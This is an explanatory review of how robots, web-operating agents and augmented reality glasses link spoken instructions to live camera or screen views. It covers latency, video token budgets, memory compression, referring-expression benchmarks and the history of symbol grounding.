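# Grounding Language Instructions in Live Visual Context: Robots, Screens and Augmented Reality

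## What it means to ground an instruction in a live view

Instruction grounding means linking the words of an instruction to the objects, places and actions available in an agent's current surroundings. The agent may be a robot in a kitchen, a program that operates a web browser, or a pair of glasses that guides its wearer through a repair. Someone gives the instruction in ordinary language, a camera or a screen supplies the view, and the agent has to act before that view goes out of date. The problem is older than today's language models, but since 2022 engineers have increasingly built such agents around these models.

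Suppose a household robot is told to "put the mug by the kettle in the dishwasher". This could mean putting the mug that is beside the kettle into the dishwasher, or putting the mug next to a kettle that is already in there. The robot can rule out the second reading by seeing that the kettle is on the counter. It then has to find the referent of "the mug by the kettle", the particular object the phrase picks out. Two mugs may stand near the kettle, and "by" doesn't specify a distance. Once the robot has chosen a mug, it must locate it relative to its own arm, because a position in the camera image doesn't determine how far the gripper must reach. The mug may be behind the kettle, or the dishwasher door may be shut. The robot also has to infer what counts as finishing the task. Most people would want the mug upside down on the rack, but they may also want the door closed afterwards or the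 cold coffee poured out first. These problems can affect one another: if the robot must open the dishwasher first, the open door may block its way to the counter.

### The problem written as a policy

An observation is what the agent's sensors capture at one moment, such as a camera frame or a screenshot. Partial observability means that an observation leaves out part of what the agent needs to know. This is normal in a kitchen, where, for example, a camera outside a closed dishwasher can't show whether the rack has room.

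Roboticists describe the agent's side of this with a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleMemVLA*, condition the policy on the instruction together with the history of observations, which comes to

π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, ℓ)

Here ℓ is the instruction, and t counts the steps of the run. o₁ to oₜ are the observations from the first step to the present one, and aₜ is the action at step t, such as moving the gripper a few millimetres. The policy π assigns a probability to each possible action, given everything to the right of the vertical bar. As *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) points out, ℓ stays the same for the whole run while the observation keeps changing. The policy therefore has to turn the same sentence into "reach left" at one moment and "pull the door handle" at another.

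The world behind the observations has its own part in the mathematics. *What Should a Navigator Remember?* (2026), which deals with robots that follow directions through a building, writes it as two steps:

sₜ₊₁ ~ T(· | sₜ, aₜ)

oₜ₊₁ ~ O(· | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

The state sₜ is the complete situation, including the layout of the rooms and the robot's position. T gives the probability of each next state after the robot acts, and O gives the probability of each observation the sensors might then return. The robot never receives sₜ itself. This model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

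The policy needs the whole history because, as Yin and colleagues observe, two situations can look identical and still call for different actions. Suppose the camera shows a kettle, no mug beside it and a closed dishwasher. Either the robot has finished its task, or someone has carried the mug off to the living room. The robot needs earlier frames to know which happened. Yet most general-purpose robot models work from one image or less than a second of video. *VLA Grounder* (2026) writes this standard practice as π(aₜ | oₜ, u), which includes the instruction u but no history.

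Two main kinds of model serve as π, or as part of it. A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images or video as input. Its output is ordinarily text, such as "the blue mug is left of the kettle", so another component has to turn that text into motion. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) count a model as a VLA only if it generates the control commands itself. Their definition excludes a system whose VLM only chooses among ready-made skills, such as a "grasp mug" routine, however well those skills work.

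### What "live" adds

A live view is incomplete and becomes outdated while the model computes, though the agent can often see more by moving the camera, opening the door or scrolling the page. A model that captions a stored photograph has neither problem, because all its evidence is in the photograph, which doesn't change.

According to *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a robot usually stands still while the model computes an action chunk, a short sequence of movements predicted in one go. It then carries out the chunk without using new images, and stops again. Computing the next chunk while the arm is still executing the current one makes the motion continuous, but each new chunk is then based on an image taken before the arm moved. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) gives an example with a delay of four steps, in which the model starts from the observation at step 5 and its output drives the robot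 from step 9 to step 16, by which time the observation is eleven steps old.

The size of the delay depends on the model, the hardware and the network. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, measures it in control steps:

d = ⌊δ / Δt⌋

where δ is the time the model takes, Δt is the time between two commands to the motors, and the brackets round down. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports 150 milliseconds for π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, and 206 for the smaller open model SmolVLA. A robot that takes 50 commands a second has a Δt of 20 milliseconds, so 150 milliseconds costs it seven steps. For π0, the predecessor of π0.5, Agouzoul tabulates estimates that run from no full step on a local data-centre chip, through one step on a consumer graphics card, to 13 steps over a 4G connection and a slow cloud server.

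Delays of that order matter even in tasks that don't demand fast reactions. Agouzoul ran SmolVLA on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in which a single arm does ordinary picking and placing, and fed it observations that were a set number of steps old. Without any correction, success fell from about 61% with no delay to between 10% and 12% with a delay of 20 steps. A small additional network that adjusts each planned movement using the newest camera frame prevented most of this loss, keeping success at about 58% at the same delay. The large model's plan was evidently still useful when each movement was corrected for the current scene. These results come from simulation, with ten attempts per task and setting, and a real kitchen would also have people moving things.

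Tang and colleagues instead add up the movements the robot has already been commanded to make, work out where the arm will be when the new chunk takes over, and give the model that position along with the old image. With this method, π0.5 kept up ping-pong rallies against a person, which it could not do when it had to stop and compute. But the calculation covers only the robot's own body, so it would miss a change such as someone picking up the mug during those 150 milliseconds.

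The agent's actions change the view too. A gripper that closes on the mug hides part of it from the camera. Once the robot has carried the mug half a metre, "the mug by the kettle" no longer describes it. If there is a second mug a little further along the counter, it now fits the description best. A policy that matches the instruction to each frame anew could put down the right mug and go back for the wrong one. To avoid this, the policy has to keep the original referent even after the description stops being true of it.

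### Robot, screen and glasses

The same formula applies to very different kinds of agents. For a program in a web browser, the kitchen instruction about the dishwasher might become "move the blue mug in my basket to the wish list". For augmented reality glasses, the instruction can stay the same, but the wearer carries it out.

| | Robot | Screen agent | Glasses or headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Camera images, plus readings of its own joints | Screenshots, sometimes with the code behind the page | Video from the wearer's viewpoint, which swings as the head turns |
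| What it can do | Move, grip, push, release | Click, type, scroll | Speak, or draw a mark over the view |
| What an error costs | A broken mug or an injured person | Often one press of "back", sometimes a payment or a deleted file | A moment's confusion, or an accident if the wearer trusts bad advice |

Screens are the easiest of these settings. Software draws the image, so it is sharp, and most pages wait for the next click, although a pop-up can still appear under the cursor between the screenshot and the click. Hidden content lies below the edge of the window or inside a closed menu, and the agent can usually bring it up without risk. A robot has to deal with depth, weight and contact, and it cannot undo a dropped cup. Augmented reality glasses view the same messy physical world as the robot, but they cannot act on it or control where their camera points. If the wearer looks away from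 the counter, the kettle leaves the camera's view. The wearer may catch a mistake, but advice that arrives two seconds late may refer to a step they have already finished.

### From the symbol grounding problem to language models in robots

This field took the word "grounding" from an argument about minds. The psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything to the program itself. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary. Each entry leads only to more entries, and the learner never gets off what Harnad calls the merry-go-round. Harnad thought the hard part was picking out the objects that the symbols refer to. He thought defenders of symbolic AI skipped this when they gave their standard reply, that the symbols need only be connected to the world in the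 right way.

Harnad proposed building meaning up from the senses. "Iconic" representations, internal copies of the shapes that things cast on the sense organs, let a creature tell two horses apart. "Categorical" representations keep only the features that separate horses from everything else, and the word "horse" attaches to those. Harnad suggested that neural networks might learn such features, and the image-reading parts of current models do something fairly similar.

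Deb Roy, a roboticist at the MIT Media Laboratory, added action to the account. In *Semiotic Schemas*, Roy (2005) argues that a belief that a cup is on the table is grounded only if the cup caused it, through light or touch, and the belief supports predictions about what would happen to the cup if the agent acted. Someone who has only heard about the cup does not hold a directly grounded belief, and neither does someone who saw it once and can never check again. A robot working from yesterday's photograph of the counter would fall short for the same reason. Roy's theory grew out of machines his group had built, including Ripley, which Roy, Hsiao and colleagues describe in *Ripley, Hand Me the Cup!* as turning spoken commands into actions suited to the situation.

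Roy also separated what words refer to from what a speaker wants done. When a customer tells a waiter "This coffee is cold!", the words refer to a particular cup, but the customer is asking for a hot one. Similarly, the speaker of the dishwasher instruction presumably wants the mug cleaned, not just moved.

Language models had already learned a great deal from text alone when Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) argued in *Experience Grounds Language* that text would not be enough. They laid out five widening "World Scopes": curated text collections, the internet, perception, embodiment and social life. They doubted that watching could replace doing, and wrote that a system with endless video would probably fail to say whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes the better frisbee, because it had never thrown one. This looks too pessimistic today as a forecast about answering questions, but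 it holds up better as a point about control, since a robot has to squeeze an object with the right force and few people have ever written down how hard that is.

Language models came into serious use in robotics in 2022, when SayCan used one to choose among skills a robot had already learned. RT-1 appeared the same year. Google's researchers trained it on 130,000 recorded episodes covering 700 tasks, and Kawaharazuka and colleagues regard it as the first VLA to unite a broad range of tasks. RT-2 followed in 2023. It started from a VLM trained on internet data, and later VLAs largely adopted this design.

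### Meaning and practical use

Researchers use "grounding" to mean several things. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, complained that language engineers apply it to any link between text and data, while cognitive scientists mean the work two speakers do to reach a shared understanding. An agent that asks "the blue one?" before it reaches for the mug is grounding in the cognitive scientists' sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five senses and argue that only one, reference to things in the world, determines whether a model's words have meaning of their own. They conclude that neither a camera nor a body is necessary or sufficient for that kind of meaning. Linking the word "mug" to an image representation doesn't explain how that representation comes to be about mugs.

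Philosophers and computer scientists have not settled whether language models can connect words to the world. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) contrasts Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's view that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning with the view of several authors who think patterns in text carry much of it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models get around Harnad's symbol grounding problem because the people who wrote their training text had already connected the words to the world. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports, mainly from a small artificial test setting, that links between words and perceptual input can form inside a multimodal model during training.

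A robot's owner doesn't need to settle that dispute. In the practical sense, an instruction is grounded if the phrase led the agent to the right object and the agent would have acted differently had the phrase or the scene been different. A model could meet every philosophical standard for grounding and still pick up the wrong mug. Success is also weaker evidence of grounding than it seems. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, warn that when a language-guided robot improves, the gain may come from better perception, more robot data or a better controller. In a kitchen with one mug and an open dishwasher, a robot that habitually clears away crockery would pass a test of "put the mug in the dishwasher" without using the instruction.

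## Getting a live camera or screen into the model

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, vectors that usually stand for words or parts of words. Before it can match "the mug by the kettle" to anything on the counter, other software has to turn the camera frame into tokens too. A live camera feed produces far more tokens than a model can handle, so designers have to decide what to leave out before they know what the user will ask.

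### From frame to tokens

The software first cuts the frame into small square patches. A visual encoder, a neural network trained on images, turns each patch into a vector that describes it. A smaller network, the projector, then converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and the results are visual tokens. *Recalling the Past to Answer the Present* (2026), on answering questions about live video, writes the conversion as

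xₜ,ᵢ = g(f(Iₜ)ᵢ)

where Iₜ is the frame at time t, f is the encoder, i picks out one patch and g is the projector. That system gets 14 × 14 = 196 visual tokens from each frame. The number depends on the size of the picture and on any merging. For example, a picture of 448 by 448 pixels cut into 14-pixel squares gives 1,024 patches, and merging every two-by-two block leaves 256 tokens.

The visual tokens must then be ordered relative to the text. Many VLMs put all the images before the text, which suits a finished clip. *StreamingVLM* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) instead alternates each second of video with the words that belong to it. The model was trained on sports commentary, with a placeholder in the silent seconds so that it also learned when to stay silent. Sound can enter through its own encoder or as text from a speech recogniser. AURA 2.0, a live video assistant built at Huawei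 and described in *Beyond Answering* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026), uses a speech recogniser. Its language model outputs tokens that may be words for a speech synthesiser, the corners of a box around an object, or a call to another program, while a VLA outputs movement.

### Frame rate and resolution

At two frames a second and 256 tokens a frame, a camera produces 512 tokens a second, or about 1.8 million an hour. The computation grows faster than the number of tokens, because each token has to be compared with all the earlier ones. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) timed an ordinary VLM, Qwen3-VL, on a data-centre chip in *VideoChat3*. Its language model took 1.1 seconds to process about 25,000 visual tokens and 42 seconds to process 200,000. This camera would produce 200,000 tokens in six and a half minutes. A live system therefore has to drop tokens, merge them, or store the results of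 earlier computation.

Whole frames are the easiest thing to drop. Neighbouring frames are mostly alike, but *Watch, Remember, Reason* (Meng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that the decisive evidence in a long video may appear only briefly. Suppose someone takes 0.6 seconds to swap the mug beside the kettle for a similar one. At one frame a second, there is a 40% chance that the whole swap falls between two frames, in which case the agent would confidently say that nobody had touched the mug.

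Lowering the resolution reduces the number of tokens per frame but loses small details. A full-HD screenshot has about two million pixels. Shrinking it to the pixel count of a 448-by-448 picture reduces 16-pixel-high letters to about five pixels, which is too small to read reliably. The model may still produce a plausible label for a button it has misread, so the error can look like a misunderstanding of the instruction.

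VideoChat3 switches between two resolutions. It watches at 224 by 224 pixels' worth of detail, and when something looks as if it may soon matter, it takes in the next stretch of video at four times as many pixels. Li and colleagues tested this on a benchmark that scores whether a model responds at the right moment:

| Resolution | Share of responses that were right | Share of right moments caught | Pixels used |
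|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | 31.9% | 37.0% | 25% |
| Always high | 22.3% | 58.8% | 100% |
| Switching | 33.1% | 44.9% | 30% |

Constant high resolution caught the most moments but also set off the most false alarms. Switching had the best combined score and used less than a third of the resources. However, switching only works if the blurred picture shows enough to prompt a closer look, so it might miss a small warning light on the dishwasher.

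Sending a text description instead of the image saves even more tokens. An object detector and a hand tracker could report "blue mug left of kettle, right hand on handle" in perhaps 15 tokens, whereas the frame takes 256. But the language model can't recover anything the detector left out, such as the coffee still in the mug. Xu and colleagues ran a related test, varying how many seconds of earlier video their model kept alongside its own past commentary. With 16 seconds of video, a judge preferred its commentary to that of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in 66% of comparisons. With only the text, the judge still preferred it in 53%, and adding one second of earlier video recovered most of the difference, raising the figure to 63%.

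### How much of the past to keep

A language model computes two vectors, a key and a value, for every token it processes, and uses them to look up information from that token when processing later ones. Storing these vectors in a "KV cache" lets the model process each frame only once. General-purpose models usually take a fixed batch of frames and give one answer, and according to *Don't Pause! Every prediction matters in a streaming video* (2026), rerunning them at every frame takes too much computation to be practical. But the cache also takes time to use, and it grows with every frame. *From Overhead to Memory* (2026) measured a system at the end of a one-hour stream and found that reading and copying the cache took about 88% of the language model's time at each step, even though the system had already discarded seven-eighths of its visual tokens.

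The simplest way to limit this growth is a sliding window, which keeps only the latest frames, and it works surprisingly well. In *A Simple Baseline for Streaming Video Understanding*, Shen, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave an unmodified VLM only the last four frames, taken one second apart. It scored 65.1% on OVO-Bench, a set of questions about live video. HERMES, a more complex system that uses the same underlying model and compresses its cache, scored 59.2%. HERMES was ahead by one point on a second benchmark.

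Shen and colleagues then tried adding older clips that seemed relevant to the question. Accuracy rose by 7.1 points on recalling earlier events, but fell by 9.2 on recognising objects in the current scene and by 8.1 on reading text. They suspect that the extra clips draw the model's attention away from the present, though they haven't shown this. They also point out that OVO-Bench has twice as many task types about the present as about the past, which favours a short window. A kitchen robot couldn't determine from four seconds of video whether it had already put a mug in the dishwasher.

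StreamingVLM uses a longer window. It keeps 512 tokens from the start of the session, which steady the model's attention, along with the latest 512 tokens of text and the last 16 seconds of video. As old frames drop out, it renumbers the remaining tokens to keep their positions within the range the model saw in training. Without the renumbering, its 66% win rate fell to 25% on continuous streams. The full method ran at up to eight frames a second on one H100 chip and kept up its commentary for more than two hours. It does not carry over well to other material. When Yan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Proact-VL*, had models comment on video games, a judge preferred StreamingVLM to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only 15% of the time. The judge preferred their own model, Proact-VL, which they had trained on such games, to Gemini 2.5 Pro 49% of the time.

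Compression is meant to discard the least useful information, whatever its age. VideoChat3 compresses video before it reaches the language model by pooling groups of up to four frames. With 2,048 frames, this cut total processing time from 44 seconds to 20. With 256 frames, it made the model slower because the encoder's extra work took more time than pooling saved. Pooling therefore suits long recordings better than a short live window.

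Other methods compress the cache itself, which requires predicting what the user will ask. In *ReSQue*, Choi, Youn and colleagues (2026) based this prediction on 570 videos with known questions. They measured how much attention each visual token received from the questions, then fitted a few stand-in queries that reproduce the average pattern. During a live stream, the system scores its cache with these queries after every six frames and keeps roughly the top 6,000 tokens in each part of the model's attention.

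With that budget, one VLM was as accurate on long videos as it was without compression, and two others scored 1.0 and 2.8 points lower. The first word of an answer came 0.11 seconds after the question, however long the stream had run. A model that processed the whole stream after receiving the question needed 1.0 second for five minutes of video and 12.8 seconds for 45 minutes. ReSQue also beat a plain sliding window by 2.7 to 11.1 points on long videos. But on footage from body-worn cameras, with questions asked while the video was still running, the sliding window did slightly better for two of the three VLMs. Choi and colleagues attribute this to recent frames mattering more when people ask questions in real time.

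Several 2026 systems therefore prioritise recent video and use less memory or computation on older video. Adding the four newest frames to the compressed memory in *Memryoshka* (2026) raised its accuracy on live-video benchmarks by 2.8 to 9.5 points. The method in *Cache Locally, Recompute Selectively for Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) limits computation by using a short window until a question arrives, then reprocesses only the relevant older tokens. AURA 2.0 keeps the latest 30 seconds of video and uses a second model to summarise everything older as timestamped text. As these summaries age, it merges them into coarser ones, which may well still record that the user put a mug in the dishwasher but may omit the mug's colour.

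### Waking the model only when something happens

Most of the video from a kitchen camera contains nothing a language model needs to process. *StreamMind* (2025) puts a small gate between the visual encoder and the language model. The encoder processes every frame, but the gate calls the language model only when it detects an event related to the user's request. The system kept up with 100 frames a second on one A100 chip. *Event-VStream* (2026) detects movement and changes in the scene's contents, and handles about 17 frames a second on a workstation graphics card. These speeds don't show which gate is better because the systems differ in both hardware and design.

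A program that operates web pages can often take a screenshot just after each of its own clicks, because most pages change only then. It will miss a notification that appears and vanishes between two clicks.

If a gate stays shut, the language model receives no sign that anything happened. From the outside, this looks the same as an agent that saw the event and judged it unimportant. A motion trigger could easily miss a kettle coming to the boil. Running a large model continuously does not solve the problem. *IPIBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could watch a video and respond when a specified event occurred. People averaged 94.7%, and no model got much above 30%. GPT-5.4 responded at the right moment in 55% of the tasks with a single event, but in only 9% of those with a recurring event. Errors included missed events and responses that came too early or too late.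 Some systems train the model itself to decide when to speak, which helps with timing but requires running it all the time.

### Adding up the delay

If someone is walking at 1.4 metres a second, an answer that takes 0.8 seconds describes the view from 1.1 metres back. Real systems have delays in this range. For AURA 2.0, Li and colleagues measured 157 milliseconds from the end of a spoken question to the first text of the reply, and 344 milliseconds to the first sound. These times don't include the age of the picture. AURA 2.0 takes in video in one-second chunks, so the model receives footage from the middle of a chunk half a second after it was captured.

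Suppose a wearer is walking towards the open dishwasher door, and the glasses have to warn them. The first and third rows below use AURA 2.0's figures, and the other two are assumptions:

| Stage | Delay | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the one-second chunk to end (average) | 0.50 s | 0.70 m |
| Camera and mobile network | 0.15 s | 0.21 m |
| Processing, up to the first sound | 0.34 s | 0.48 m |
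| Saying "careful, the dishwasher is open" | 1.50 s | 2.10 m |
| Total | 2.49 s | 3.49 m |

An unprompted warning would be slightly faster because it skips speech recognition. But speaking the sentence takes longer than all the steps before it, so a beep or a one-word warning would save more time than a faster chip. Generating text also takes time. Yan and colleagues' Proact-VL took 0.35 to 0.43 seconds to process each one-second chunk. Taking in the new frames took about 0.1 seconds, and most of the rest was spent generating a few words. A robot can act before finishing a sentence, but its first movement still has to wait for the model.

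Errors caused by delay are easy to overlook in testing. "The mug is on your left" may be correct for the frame the model used but wrong by the time the wearer hears it, and a test that compares the answer with that frame will mark it as correct.

### On the device or in the cloud

A model that runs on the glasses or the robot avoids the network delay, keeps the video private and still works when the connection drops. The main obstacle is memory. Proact-VL, built on a model with seven billion parameters, used 16 to 17 gigabytes of memory, more than most phones have. Storing the parameters less precisely can shrink a model considerably but loses some accuracy. The other option is to use a model with fewer parameters.

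Shen and colleagues tested several sizes of Qwen3-VL with the same four-frame window. On questions about the present scene, the two-billion-parameter version scored 76.1% and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 83.6%. The gap was much wider on the backward-looking questions, 45.0% against 63.4%, although some of those test whether a model resists a false suggestion rather than what it remembers. A small model on the device may therefore be good enough to find the mug but much less dependable on questions about what happened to the mug earlier.

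A cloud server can run the larger model, but the user then depends on the connection and on how busy the server is. On a server with two data-centre chips, AURA 2.0's time to the first sound rose from 344 to 601 milliseconds when 16 people used it at once. Agouzoul's estimates for π0 showed that a robot's delay also depends on the connection and the server.

Designers can also run a gate or a small model on the device and use a large model in the cloud for harder questions. This saves bandwidth and battery, but the cloud model can't use frames the device never sent. If the gate skipped the frames that show someone moving a mug, the cloud model can't later identify who moved it unless the device kept a recording.

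## Finding what a phrase refers to

After receiving a camera frame, the agent has to work out which part of it "the mug by the kettle" describes. Computer vision researchers call this referring expression comprehension. *FORUM* (2026) notes that a description picks out its target by category, context, attributes and relations to other objects. In this example, the agent has to recognise mugs, find the kettle and judge which mug is close to it.

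### Points, boxes and masks

The answer can be a point, a box or a mask. A point is one pair of pixel coordinates. A box is an upright rectangle around the object, and four numbers give its left, top, right and bottom edges. A mask marks every pixel that belongs to the object.

Researchers score boxes by intersection over union (IoU). This is the area that the predicted box A shares with the correct box B, divided by the area the two cover together:

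IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the mug fills the box from (100, 100) to (200, 220), in pixels from the top left corner of the picture, and a model predicts the box from (120, 110) to (220, 230). Each box has an area of 100 × 120 = 12,000. The overlap is 80 pixels wide and 110 high, an area of 8,800. Together the boxes cover 24,000 − 8,800 = 15,200, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 8,800 / 15,200 ≈ 0.58.

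Most benchmarks accept any IoU above 0.5, so this answer would pass. That threshold is reasonable for checking which of two mugs the speaker meant, because a box around the wrong mug would usually have an IoU near zero. But if the handle takes up the leftmost 20 pixels of the mug, the predicted box misses it completely. Stricter thresholds can lower scores sharply. *Chain-of-Caption* (2026) reports that NVILA-8B, an open VLM, scored above 80% at 0.5 and below 5% at 0.9.

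A point is enough for a screen agent that needs somewhere to click, or for augmented reality glasses that display an arrow over a mug, but it doesn't indicate the object's size. A box is useful for cropping the image for a closer look, or for tracking the mug as the camera moves. A robot that has to grip the mug needs its outline, which a mask provides.

A mask also helps with the step from the picture to the room. If a camera has a focal length of f pixels, an object that appears u pixels to the right of the picture's centre, at depth Z, lies this far to the right of the camera's axis:

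X = Z · u / f

With f = 600, u = 150 and a depth of 0.8 metres, the mug is 0.2 metres to the right. A box around the mug also contains some of the wall behind it, which an accurate mask would exclude. If the software read the wall's depth, say 1.4 metres, it would place the mug 0.35 metres to the right and 0.6 metres too far back.

### Comparing vectors and detecting boxes

One way to find the mug is to compare vectors. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures with captions, converts both pictures and phrases into vectors called embeddings. A picture and a caption that fits it get vectors v and w that point in similar directions, which the program measures by their cosine similarity:

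cos(v, w) = v · w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

The program first needs other software to supply a set of candidate regions. It makes one picture for each candidate, embeds it, and chooses the candidate whose picture is most similar to the phrase. Cutting out each mug would lose the kettle, so RedCircle keeps the whole picture and draws a red circle around the candidate, while FGVP blurs everything around the candidate. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists accuracies of 59.4% for RedCircle and 63.3% for FGVP on RefCOCOg, a collection of photographs with written descriptions of single objects. One vector has to summarise the entire picture, so it can easily lose the fact that one mug is nearer the kettle.

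Open-vocabulary detectors use the words earlier in the process. An ordinary object detector can detect only a fixed list of categories, which may not include "mug". *Grounding DINO* (2023) accepts free text. It uses the image features and the text features to adjust each other, uses the text to select promising places in the image, fits a box at each place and scores the boxes against the words. The program then discards boxes with low scores. In one test, Yang and colleagues kept the Grounding DINO boxes that scored above 0.27 and passed them to SAM, a segmentation model, which traced a mask inside each box.

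These detectors are good at finding all the mugs in a picture. *RefBench-PRO* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the detectors have trouble with longer and more complex descriptions because their understanding of language is limited. A VLM has a full language model to interpret the phrase, but it has to give the location as tokens.

### Writing a location as text

Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025), in *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, describe two ways for a vision-language model (VLM) to give the location of a box in a picture. It can write the box's corners as ordinary digits, such as 142, 67, 298, 134. Alternatively, its designers can divide the picture into a grid and add a new token to the vocabulary for each grid step. With digits, the model can use what it has already learned from text about the order of numbers, but it uses the same "3" for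 a position and for a count of mugs. With new tokens, it has to learn their meaning from scratch. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit think the evidence slightly favours digits, but note that nobody has compared the two methods thoroughly.

GroundingPI, a model with about four billion parameters, provides more recent evidence for using new tokens for coordinates. In *Grounding PI*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) divided the picture's width and height into 1,000 steps each, so one step across a full-HD frame is about two pixels. The model writes a label followed by four coordinate tokens for a box or two for a point, or "None" if the object isn't there. When Yu and colleagues used digits instead, the average score fell from 73.7 to 71.2 and the model ran at a quarter of the speed. Shorter answers save time in a live view. On ordinary photographs, GroundingPI used 7.6 tokens per box, including labels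 and markers, while SEED1.5-VL, an earlier model, used 148.8.

After general training on images and text, GroundingPI learned to imitate correct boxes and points. It then produced eight answers to each question, and reinforcement learning strengthened those that scored better than the others. The scores depended on how well the boxes overlapped with the correct ones and whether the model had found every object, with penalties for duplicates and oversized boxes. A reward based on overlap distinguishes a coordinate that is one pixel off from one that is a hundred pixels off, whereas imitation alone treats both simply as wrong tokens.

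### Numbering the candidates

Set-of-mark prompting lets a VLM identify a region without outputting coordinates. A segmentation model divides the picture into regions, and a program draws a number on each. The VLM receives the marked picture and the phrase, and outputs a number such as "4". The program then looks up the mask for that number.

Yang and colleagues place the number for the smallest region first. For each larger region, they leave out the area that smaller regions already cover, then put the number at the point farthest from any edge. Otherwise, the number for the counter could land on the mug.

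Yang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision model, using a sample of 100 photographs. GPT-4V found the right object 25.7% of the time when it had to write coordinates and 86.4% of the time when it could give the number marked on the object. *Spatial-LLaVA* (2025) suggests that marks also make a model rely less on what is usually true. Without them, it may assume that a cup on the floor beside a table is on the table.

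*Contrastive Region Guidance* (2024) found that the marks generally lowered the scores of the open LLaVA models, possibly because these models were poor at reading text in pictures. Even GPT-4V made mistakes. When asked for the person in one photograph, it gave the number marking the person's backpack. The VLM also can't choose a region that the segmentation model missed. When Yang and colleagues replaced the automatic masks with hand-drawn ones, the average overlap with the correct mask rose from 75.6% to 90.1%.

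In live video, the program would have to keep each object's number the same from frame to frame. Otherwise, "4" might be the mug in one frame and the kettle in the next. Newer VLMs can write coordinates well enough that they often don't need numbered marks.

### How accurate current models are

Yu and colleagues compared GroundingPI with 44 other models on 34 benchmarks. GroundingPI averaged 73.7%, while GPT-6 Astra, a much larger general-purpose model from OpenAI, averaged 71.5%. The box scores below are averages over several IoU thresholds, and missed objects and false boxes both lower them. For crowded scenes, a point is correct if it falls inside the object's mask.

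| Test | Grounding DINO | Qwen3-VL-4B | GPT-6 Astra | GroundingPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described objects in photographs, boxes | 45.2 | 75.2 | 77.8 | 83.9 |
| Crowded scenes, boxes | 24.9 | 14.0 | 65.0 | 74.5 |
| Crowded scenes, points | 32.9 | 21.7 | 86.6 | 81.3 |
| Small objects filmed from drones, boxes | 34.5 | 31.1 | 37.1 | 40.4 |
| Spatial instructions, points | 14.3 | 49.0 | 85.9 | 75.5 |

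In crowded scenes, GPT-6 Astra was better at locating objects and GroundingPI was better at outlining them. GroundingPI does not lead on every measure. An older model, DeepSeek-VL2 with 27 billion parameters, scored about 88 on the described objects in the first row.

Placing the edges of a box precisely remains difficult. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, GroundingPI scored 81.2 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 22.8 at 0.95. On the drone pictures it scored 3.3 at 0.95. The same error lowers IoU more when the object is small. An error of one pixel both across and down reduces IoU to 0.96 for a box 100 pixels square and to 0.68 for a box 10 pixels square.

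Models that are better at locating things also seem to help robots act. Yu and colleagues attached the same movement module to GroundingPI and eight other models and trained them all on the same robot data. The policy built on GroundingPI did best in five of six simulated manipulation tests. But when they trained the policies in tidy scenes and tested them with clutter and different lighting, the GroundingPI policy succeeded only 17.6% of the time, and the runner-up 14.1%. Even with a good model for finding things, most of the difficulty of acting in an unfamiliar kitchen evidently remains.

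The standard photographs also make the task look easier than it is. Descriptions in RefCOCO, a sister collection of RefCOCOg, average fewer than four words. *Ref-Adv* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test, using photographs that show at least three objects of the same kind. At least one object other than the target fits part of the description, so a model has to use the whole description. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open VLM, scored 92.7% on RefCOCO and 58.3% on this test. Of the newer models that Dong and colleagues ran on the public part of the test, the best scored 68.0%, and 56.6% when the picture contained seven or more lookalikes.

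Dong and colleagues also replaced every description with "the one". Qwen2.5-VL-72B still found the intended object in 35.1% of the RefCOCO cases and 21.4% of those in Ref-Adv, the harder test. Shuffling the words of the description lowered its score by 9.9 points on RefCOCO and 16.8 on Ref-Adv. A high score on RefCOCO is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell "the mug by the kettle" from "the kettle by the mug".

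Reasoning before answering helps. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B that does so scored 59.5% on the public part of Ref-Adv, compared with 47.2% for the version that answers immediately. The extra reasoning takes time, which may be acceptable before a robot starts to move but not on a pair of glasses. Dong and colleagues deliberately looked for confusing pictures, so the failure rate should be lower in an ordinary kitchen, unless it contains several similar objects, such as a row of mugs.

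### The ways people describe things

In *From Speech-to-Spatial*, Kim, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) studied how people describe objects to someone at a distance. Over a video call, eight participants each told a ninth which file or folder to select on a shared computer screen. The ninth followed instructions literally and said as little as possible. Each session had 30 tasks, half with speech alone and half with a tool for drawing on the screen.

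Of the 187 references Kim and colleagues noted, 57.6% described the target by its direct features, such as "the red file". Another 31.2% used a relation to something else, such as "the one to the left of the yellow file", and 11.2% relied on memory, such as "the file we previously selected". People also combined these types. "The folder behind the one we selected earlier" uses both a relation and a memory, which the percentages count separately. When the drawing tool was available, participants often just marked the target and said "that one".

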